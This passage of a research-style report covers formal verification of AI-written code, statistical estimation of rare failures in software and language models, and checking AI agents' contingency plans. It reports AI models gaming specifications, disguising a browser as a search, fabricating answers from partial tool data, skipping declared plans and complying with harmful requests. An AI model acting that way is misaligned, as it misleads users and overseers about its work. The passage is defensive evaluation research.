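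Those tasks were mostly small, but *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whole collections of code. It used 43 real projects translated into Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best AI agent completed 27 of the 43. Ten projects were not completed by any agent, often because their specifications concerned rules that several parts of the program had to maintain together. Sometimes an agent avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that satisfied the same specifications. That is legitimate if the specifications are complete, but if they do not cover a failure, the simpler program may not handle it.

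Agents have also written proofs on a scale that few human teams could produce. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Many Claude Code agents worked in parallel and wrote 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq). *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents like these do better than systems built specially for proof.

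### Who checks the specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so its value depends on that specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software issues and used them to evaluate the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the model's patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. When the model received a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification and prove its code against that, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

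One of the 500 issues involves a plotting program that cut off part of a graph. A correct specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large also satisfies the specification, and a proof checker will accept code that draws it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a similar case from a programming contest. The task was to make the best rectangle from a set of sticks, but one model's specification required only a valid one.

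A specification can also exclude the error handler through a precondition, which is something a function may assume when it starts. If an AI system adds the precondition "the disk has enough space", the proof no longer has to cover a full disk, and a handler that loses data will pass. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains models to write verified programs, therefore compares each submission with a fixed specification. It lets the model add assertions inside the code to help the proof, but penalises new preconditions because they reduce what has to be proved. It also rejects proofs that assume what they should prove. In one set of training runs, such violations fell to 0.4% of submissions on one task once they stopped earning a reward.

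That comparison works only if a correct specification already exists. To check a new specification, Ma and colleagues use several tests that resemble ordinary software testing. The specification must accept the corrected program and reject both the original faulty program and most mutants of the corrected one. Other AI models then try to write wrong programs that satisfy it. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes another method, which turns each ordinary test case into a statement to prove about the specification.

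Ye and colleagues also let agents submit machine-checked proofs that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference program was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

These methods are weaker for exception paths than for ordinary behaviour. Test cases that never include a full disk cannot show that the specification ignores one. Ma and colleagues also use axioms, statements that the proof takes for granted, to describe each existing function that a patch calls. They test these axioms on random and AI-written inputs, which may never trigger a failure caused by the program's environment, so an axiom that wrongly states that a function will succeed could pass the tests. The researchers acknowledge that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

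People therefore still have to read the specification, but may not need to read all of it. In the xv6 project, most of the specifications are intermediate steps, and Rocq checks that they lead to the final theorem. The project's automatic checks also list the axioms that theorem depends on. A reviewer can concentrate on the theorem, the definitions it uses and those axioms, and leave most of the 1.6 million lines to the proof checker.

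## Estimating the risk in behaviour no test has reached

Most programs have not been proved correct, and their tests exercise only a small part of what they can do. A long run of passing tests is still evidence about the untested behaviour. Statistical methods use that evidence to bound or estimate the remaining risk without identifying which branch might fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a program fails on a random input with an unknown probability *p*. As with the chance of missing one known branch, *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find an upper limit on *p*, set that probability to 5%:

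(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* independent tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce *n* passes in a row less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 passing tests, the limit is 0.03%.

The true rate may be far below the limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a language model that developers had trained further to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples from either the original or the retrained model typically contain no failures. The limit is then 0.15% for both, so this test is too small to show whether the training helped. Telling the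 two rates apart took a few hundred thousand samples.

### One failure in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation rather than number of tests. Some safety-critical systems are required to fail less than once per billion hours, a requirement that Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say prompted their work on the subject. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. Fixing the fault changes the program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

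In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined two ways to establish very low failure rates without impractically long testing, and rejected both. The first, reliability growth models, extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers fix faults, but it too needs an impractical amount of testing to reach such low rates. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and run them together. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two teams may overlook the same unusual input, and showing by experiment that they have not would require testing the pair for billions of hours.

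Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs. Suppose that the observer considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees the program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 10,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 10,000 without failure, and a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of failing in the next hour. An observer can justify an hourly failure probability of one in a billion only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether good engineering practice, fault-tolerant design and experience with similar systems could support such a belief. Combining these sources helped, but not nearly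 enough to justify the one-in-a-billion figure.

Standards bodies have largely accepted the point. DO-178C gives no guidance on reliability models because its writers had no confidence in the models' results. Developers of the most critical avionics software therefore have to meet coverage and process requirements but do not have to demonstrate a failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

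### Good-Turing estimates

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the fact that all of them passed. Testers usually also know which behaviours each test produced, such as which branches it took. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War, found a way to use such records to estimate how much remains unseen. The chance that the next test shows something new is about

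*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in *n* tests. If a million tests have produced 50 such behaviours, the estimate is 50/1,000,000, or 0.00005. About one test in 20,000 should then show something new.

To see why this works, let behaviour *i* have probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. For it to appear first in the next test, all *n* earlier tests must miss it and the next one must hit it. Adding up these probabilities for all behaviours gives the chance of something new:

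Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is

Σ *n* *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

The second sum divided by *n* is almost identical to the first, so behaviours seen once are a good guide to those not yet seen.

The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen behaviours but not their number. In the example, a single behaviour with probability 0.00005 would already have occurred about 50 times, so the total must be spread over many much rarer ones. The estimate also doesn't show whether any of them is faulty. If all million tests passed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.000003 on the failure rate, well below 0.00005. But that limit holds only if the test oracle would have detected every failure, while the Good-Turing estimate requires only a record of what ran.

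### When a fuzzer can stop

Fuzzers can run forever, so their users need a way to decide when to stop. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treated fuzzing as a biologist's survey of species, in which each input is a sample and each branch or path it exercises is a species. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will discover a new species. It is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal the program's first bug, provided that any input that reveals a bug also discovers a new species. This condition fails if the program silently gives a wrong answer on a path that earlier inputs have already exercised.

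The estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, which is true of a fuzzer that generates inputs blindly. Fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop adapt by building on their earlier discoveries. Once such a fuzzer has an input close to a rare branch, its chance of reaching that branch may rise from one in a million to one in a hundred. Mutating that input also soon repeats the behaviour that made it interesting, so that behaviour no longer counts as seen once. The estimate can therefore fall while the true chance of a discovery rises.

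Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz called this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that the classical estimators greatly underestimated the risk, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk level. They proposed new estimators that account for the bias.

Even a corrected estimate describes only the fuzzer's next input, and a customer's next input comes from somewhere else.

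### When real use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that testers draw each test at random from the operational profile (how often different inputs and events occur in real use), independently of the other tests. An emergency changes those frequencies. Suppose a payment service has an error handler for a lost database connection, and the handler loses half the payments that reach it. In normal operation one request in ten million reaches the handler, so the overall failure rate is one in 20 million. A million random tests would probably all pass, and the resulting limit of three in a million would be correct for normal operation. When the database goes down, every request reaches the handler and the service loses half its payments, a failure rate far above that limit.

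Testers can partly solve this by simulating the rare condition and sampling test cases under it. If 3,000 tests pass while the database is disconnected, the failure rate during such an outage is below about 0.1%, as long as the simulated outage resembles a real one.

Attackers are harder to allow for because they choose the input. In the storage function used earlier to illustrate symbolic execution, a random input causes a division by zero about once in a trillion tries, but an attacker who has read the code can cause it every time. The risk from an attacker therefore depends on whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find, neither of which can be determined from a low failure rate on random inputs.

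### The probability of a rare output from a language model

Nobody can list a language model's behaviours as branches, and users send these models billions of prompts a day, so developers want to know the probability of outputs too rare to appear in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a small version of this problem in which the answers could be checked. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) first as its next output. Wu and Hilton used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of Python tokens. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts per model and distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could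 run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. If a prompt is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution *q* as under the original *p*, a hit on it counts as only 1/10,000. In general, the estimate is the average over the sampled prompts of

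*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) if prompt *x* produces the output, and 0 if it does not.

One method builds *q* by adjusting each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that have a joint effect.

The remaining two methods fit a distribution to the numbers inside the model and extrapolate into the tail, so they don't need to find a prompt that produces the output. The better one splits the model's last internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so *n* real samples yield *n*² artificial ones.

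Importance sampling did best, followed by this splitting method. The simplest extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

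The experiment is far from practical use, because developers could filter out a single bad token and the failures that worry them involve long outputs or actions. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring the methods, partly because many estimates were zero and their scoring rule can't handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know these probabilities in a real deployment. They propose a scoring rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

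Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million, for instance, becomes six steps of one in ten. Their version moves through the model's internal states instead of its prompts. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, it did better than the earlier splitting method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

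In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used staged sampling to estimate how often artificial prompts provoke extremely long responses from models whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates used as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers built the prompts from random points in another model's token space, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

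### Rare responses to an ordinary prompt

Chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if it is sent again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

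To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activity towards compliance, sampled from the copy, and reweighted the results. This matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the risk by orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to 0.0015 after a paraphrase. Their 10,000 check samples were far too few to confirm the lower figure, but ordinary sampling did confirm that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful outputs sooner. Testing only one wording of each request could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk.

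Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, starts from a model trained to avoid a failure. It reverses the effect of that training and continues in the same direction, past the model before that training, until the failure is common. It measures the failure rate there, then estimates the trained model's rate by extrapolating back along the same line and by reweighting the failures. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. ALE could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled samples, but it needs full access to the model before and after the training.

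Reweighting can underestimate the risk if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one, because failures that the altered model rarely produces will usually be missing from the sample. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods reproduce a model's real rare responses. They used a very small model, responses of at most 50 tokens, and behaviours that a simple text search could detect. Even so, no method was both efficient and faithful. Prompting the model to misbehave was efficient but gave unrepresentative examples, while the more faithful methods needed so many real examples that they saved little work.

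### Forecasting a deployment from a small evaluation

An evaluation may contain a thousand prompts, while a deployment may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the smaller set to predict how likely the worst prompt in the larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each evaluation prompt, they measure an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response shows the behaviour. This probability is informative even if no sampled response has shown the behaviour. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

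A simplified example shows what the line implies. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line means that it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten:

| Prompts | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 |
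| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and searched them for key words, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

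The combined risk across all prompts matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If a billion prompts each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but even that may not be enough for an accurate forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a trend that is linear across the evaluation prompts can curve beyond them, and that deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation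 missed. If one prompt in a hundred million is of that kind, a million evaluation prompts will probably include none, while ten billion deployment prompts will include about a hundred.

No forecaster can predict scores on prompts unlike any it has seen, so Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the models to make their worst cases more predictable. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But the training requires a large sample of the rare prompts, and a model may learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer.

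OpenAI gets closer to the operational profile by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replaced the old model's last response in real ChatGPT conversations with one from a new model, then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, although they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

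The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools behaving differently, and less to changes in what users asked. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial testing to look for those.

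## Checking the contingency branches of AI-generated plans

AI agents are language models that act through software tools, for example to repair a server or arrange a delivery. Many write a plan before they start. People can check this plan, including the parts meant for rare outcomes, without first collecting enough runs to estimate a failure rate.

A conditional plan specifies what to do for each outcome the agent may observe. It forms a graph in which each node is an action. Each arrow leaving a node is one possible outcome of that action and leads to the next action or to an end point. A contingency branch is the part of the plan that runs only if an unwanted outcome occurs, like an error handler in a program.

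### Plans that always succeed and plans that keep trying

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish plans by what they guarantee when an action can have several outcomes:

- A weak plan reaches its goal for at least one combination of outcomes.
- A strong plan reaches its goal for every combination.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat actions. Success always remains possible, and every run that ends has reached the goal.

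*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) gives the example of a robot that tries to pick up an object until it succeeds. This plan is guaranteed to finish only if we assume that some attempt will eventually succeed. If each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the first ten attempts all fail in about one run in a thousand. But if someone has bolted the object to the table, the assumption is false and the robot will never finish.

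That assumption looks doubtful for the tools that AI agents use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) draws on bug reports from 1,774 open-source projects that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. GPT-4o classified 91% of the 13,824 failures as permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until somebody fixed the cause. Bug reports over-represent persistent failures, as the researchers acknowledge, so the true share is probably lower. Still, an agent that retries after every failure will often repeat a call that cannot work.

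A planner can find a strong plan by working backwards. In the notation of Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, *T*<sub>0</sub> is the set of states in which the goal is already true. Each later set is

*T*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *T*<sub>*i*</sub> together with every state where some action has all its outcomes in *T*<sub>*i*</sub>

The planner repeats this until the set stops growing. If the set then contains the starting state, a strong plan exists. Replacing "all its outcomes" with "at least one outcome" gives the states that have a weak plan.

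When no strong plan exists, the planner built by Aminof and colleagues returns a best-effort plan, which follows a strong plan from any state that has one and a weak plan from any state that has only a weak plan. Finding a strong or weak plan can take time exponential in the size of the problem's description. Checking a finished plan is usually easier because the checker has to follow only the actions the plan chooses.

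### A repair plan with 27 runs

Suppose that the disk in an online shop's server is failing, and an AI agent proposes moving the shop to a spare server. The cells of this invented plan give each outcome and the agent's response to it:

| Action | Good outcome | Mixed outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the orders to the spare | complete: go on | partial: fill the gaps from last night's backup | failed: restore last night's backup |
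| Start the database on the spare | starts: go on | starts with errors: repair its index | does not start: move the old server's software licence to the spare and start again |
| Send customers to the spare | all requests succeed: erase the old disk | some fail: keep both servers and call an engineer | all fail: send customers back to the old server |

The plan has three observation points with three outcomes each, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible runs. It would have fewer if some outcomes ended it early. Ten such points would allow 59,049 runs. A retry loop makes the number of runs unlimited, but it may add few new states, so a model checker can often still finish.

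The plan contains two mistakes. In six of the 27 runs, the copy is partial or fails, all customer requests then succeed, and the plan erases the old disk, which holds the only copy of the newest orders. In three other runs, the plan moves the licence and later sends customers back to the old server, which can no longer run the database. Separately from the plan, last night's backup is unreadable.

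Structural coverage measures how many of the nine outcomes the tests have taken. Three simulator runs can take them all, if one has only good outcomes, one only mixed outcomes and one only bad outcomes. The run with only bad outcomes exposes the licence mistake. None of the three combines an incomplete copy with a fully successful switch, so the lost orders go unnoticed at 100% coverage. Nine well-chosen runs can include every pair of outcomes and would expose both mistakes. In the simulator, the backup always works, so no number of simulated runs would reveal that the real one doesn't.

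Engineers who inject failures would run the plan on test equipment and make one action fail at a time. When they make the copy fail, the agent has to restore the real backup, and the engineers discover that the backup is unreadable. When they make the copy incomplete, the agent erases the old disk. The shop is still open and working, so they will notice the missing orders only if their test oracle compares the orders before and after. They will miss the licence mistake, which appears only when two actions fail in the same run.

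A model checker explores all 27 runs. Given the properties that no order is ever lost and that customers are never sent to a server without a working database, it returns a counterexample for each mistake. It misses the unreadable backup because restoring a backup always produces usable data in its formal model.

### The Remote Agent

NASA had an early chance to compare these methods on its Remote Agent, the first AI system to operate a spacecraft in flight. Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998. Its planner produced plans from mission goals, its executive carried them out, and a third program diagnosed failures and suggested recoveries.

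*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN in April and May 1997 to check part of the executive, which was still in development. SPIN cannot read Lisp, so the group had to rewrite the code as a formal model. Rewriting about 3,000 lines of Lisp as a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks. The checking took about a week, and each run took between half a second and 20 seconds.

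The group checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that a task is eventually stopped if something it depends on, such as a camera being switched on, stops being true. Using SPIN, they found five errors. One broke the rule about locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors.

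One error was in a monitoring process that slept until something on the spacecraft changed. A counter went up with every change, and the process went to sleep only if the counter matched its last known value. If a change arrived between this comparison and the start of sleep, the process still went to sleep and missed it. The group recommended making the comparison and the start of sleep a single uninterruptible step.

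The Remote Agent then went through conventional testing. Over 18 months, engineers ran ordinary scenarios and variations on them, mostly in simple simulators, and fixed 100 to 200 bugs. They also ran more than 300 hours of tests on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight system testbed.

On 17 May 1999, the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1. By 7 the next morning it had met 70% of its objectives, but its executive was stuck and had failed to carry out a command. The spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. Two processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One of them had checked a counter, found no change, and gone to sleep just as the signal arrived. SPIN had found the same mistake in another part of the program two years earlier.

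The mission team interrupted the experiment and found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. On Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario that met the remaining objectives. They had also written a patch but decided not to send it, because they hadn't tested it enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

Havelund's group had no contact with the people who had diagnosed the fault, and tried to find it themselves over the weekend. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who were given no hint about the suspected error, built a small formal model from those lines. On Sunday the model checker reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight. The earlier discovery had helped, because members of both groups recognised the pattern.

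The programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check ended. That check was a trial of the technique and was not meant to approve the whole executive. Even for the part it covered, a clean result would have been good evidence but not proof, because nobody had proved that the 500-line model preserved every error in the Lisp program. Checking the spacecraft's plan would not have caught the problem in flight either, because the plan was sound and it was the program carrying it out that stopped.

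### Errors of translation and errors of planning

In 1997, translation took far more work than checking. Language models can now do the translation, which makes it practical to check a plan an agent has just written. But a wrong translation can make a good plan fail the check or a bad one pass.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured the effect. They gave language models plans written in ordinary English and asked for two things. One was a formal model for the checker NuSMV, with a variable for each fact, a rule for each action's requirements and effects, and a counter to keep the actions in order. The other was the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, which expresses statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. NuSMV then decided whether the plan reached its goal, and the researchers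 compared its verdicts with the known answers:

| Language model and method | No verdict | Correct, where there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, simply asked | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, translation and checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, simply asked | 0% | 99.6% |

GPT-5 judged nearly every plan correctly when asked directly, so most of the mistakes in the third row probably arose in translation. The paper's other figures imply that the process rejected about 13 good plans for every bad one it approved. Rejecting a good plan is safer than approving a bad one, but a team that sees many false alarms may start to ignore them. Translation and checking also took three times as long as asking GPT-5 directly.

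These results favour simply asking, but the plans were fixed sequences of actions, so each had only one run to check. The experiment did not include plans with thousands of runs, where a checker's advantage should be greatest. A checker also returns a counterexample that a person can examine.

Ramani and colleagues found some GPT-5 translations that passed the check without fully matching the plan's intent. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in translations of requirements. More than 90% of the formulas from leading models are well formed, but many do not express the intended property. In the repair plan, for example, an engineer may require that the agent not erase the old disk until the copy is complete. A language model might turn this into "eventually the copy is complete". A plan could satisfy that formula even if it erased the disk by mistake and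 filled the gaps from an old backup an hour later.

A checker can help find some of these errors. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), one language model extracts the variables, actions and conditions from a description, another writes the formal model, and a loop revises that model whenever the checker returns a counterexample. The loop needs supervision because a counterexample can come from a bad translation or a bad design. If the design is at fault, revising the formal model until the counterexample disappears hides the problem. People still do some of this work. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) covers seven articles on generating formal models for model checking, and includes a case in which researchers corrected the models by hand before checking them.

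Other systems let users supply the rules. *VeriPlan* (2025) model-checks a language model's plan against user-defined constraints. Participants in its user study rated the language model as more useful and reliable with the checker than without it, though such ratings measure confidence, not whether the plans were right. *U-Define* (2026) translates constraints from ordinary language and combines model checking with a language model's judgement, which suits preferences that are hard to state in logic.

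### Failures injected into agents' tools

A formal check assumes that the agent will recognise each outcome and respond as planned. Researchers test this assumption by making an agent's tools fail on purpose.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze, with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A tool may return an error message or plausible but wrong data, and it may do so on the first call only or on every call. A good agent tries again, switches to another tool or, if neither can work, stops. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned the agent about tool failures and suggested how to recover. These are the shares of tasks completed:

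| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Error message, first call | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, every call | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data, first call | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong data, every call | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Wrong data did the most damage, even when a second call would have returned the right answer. An example in the repair plan would be a copying tool that reports a complete copy after saving only half the orders. The agent would then never enter the branch for a partial copy, even if that branch is correct. Strong plans, as Aminof and colleagues define them, assume that the agent can always observe the true state, and a silent failure breaks that assumption.

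Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on real files and databases and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended with the right answer, and 6% to 26% with a wrong answer stated as fact. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended in a false answer. In one of these runs, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 from half the rows of a table, when the true total was $48,750. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15% of runs ended in a false answer, and in 78% the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

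Kaynar and colleagues found that, when faults were persistent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for agents that repeated it at most once. Agents that gave false answers had usually not noticed a problem. Telling agents never to invent values reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data.

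Whether a run finishes is a poor measure of recovery. Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in the proportions they had found in bug reports, and between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and software. But the average task-completion score, assigned by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion.

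*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests whether a fix works. It records all the tool responses from a normal run, replays them with one response changed, and then repeats the same fault with the fix in place. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios. For the weakest, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. No fix helped much with out-of-date data, where that agent passed only 3 or 4 scenarios in 10. Asked for India's current population, three of the five agents gave the figure from the 2011 census, although the tool's response included the year.

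Passing such a test can also overstate an agent's ability. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs may have the same injected fault and the same result, even though a later tool response corrects the false information in only one of them. The agent that received the correction may have recovered by luck. To get evidence of how well an agent detects faults, a tester has to record what information the agent had and when.

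### When the agent departs from the plan

A plan's guarantee covers only the outcomes in the formal model, as the example of the unreadable backup shows. It also covers only the plan that somebody checked, and agents often deviate from it.

In most current systems the plan is just text in the agent's prompt. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software issues. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or changed their order. Runs that followed the plan more closely succeeded more often, although agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations.

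Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave agents plans that the same language model had written. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out its steps in order, even with extra actions in between. On three benchmarks, agents followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model (the paper's summary gives 22% as the minimum), and on a fourth in 42% to 68%. They followed longer plans less often, and on the first three benchmarks they followed at most 11% of plans with more than ten steps. Proving something about a plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it more than half the time.

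When an agent replans, it explicitly discards the checked plan and the guarantee that came with it. Suppose the copy fails because the spare server is full. The plan doesn't mention a full disk, so the agent writes a new plan that begins by deleting old files from the spare. Nobody has checked whether those files matter. Agents replan mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when people wanted a checked plan.

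Vague steps also make a plan hard to check, even when the agent never replans. Suppose the plan's only instruction for a database that won't start is "resolve the problem". To check this step, an engineer must decide which actions it could involve. If the formal model allows any action, the checker will find a run in which the agent erases the disk, and will reject every plan that contains such a step. If the formal model assumes that the step fixes the problem, the plan passes without any check of how the agent would fix it. The agent's actual response depends on a language model's judgement at that moment.

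### Restricting, rechecking and stopping

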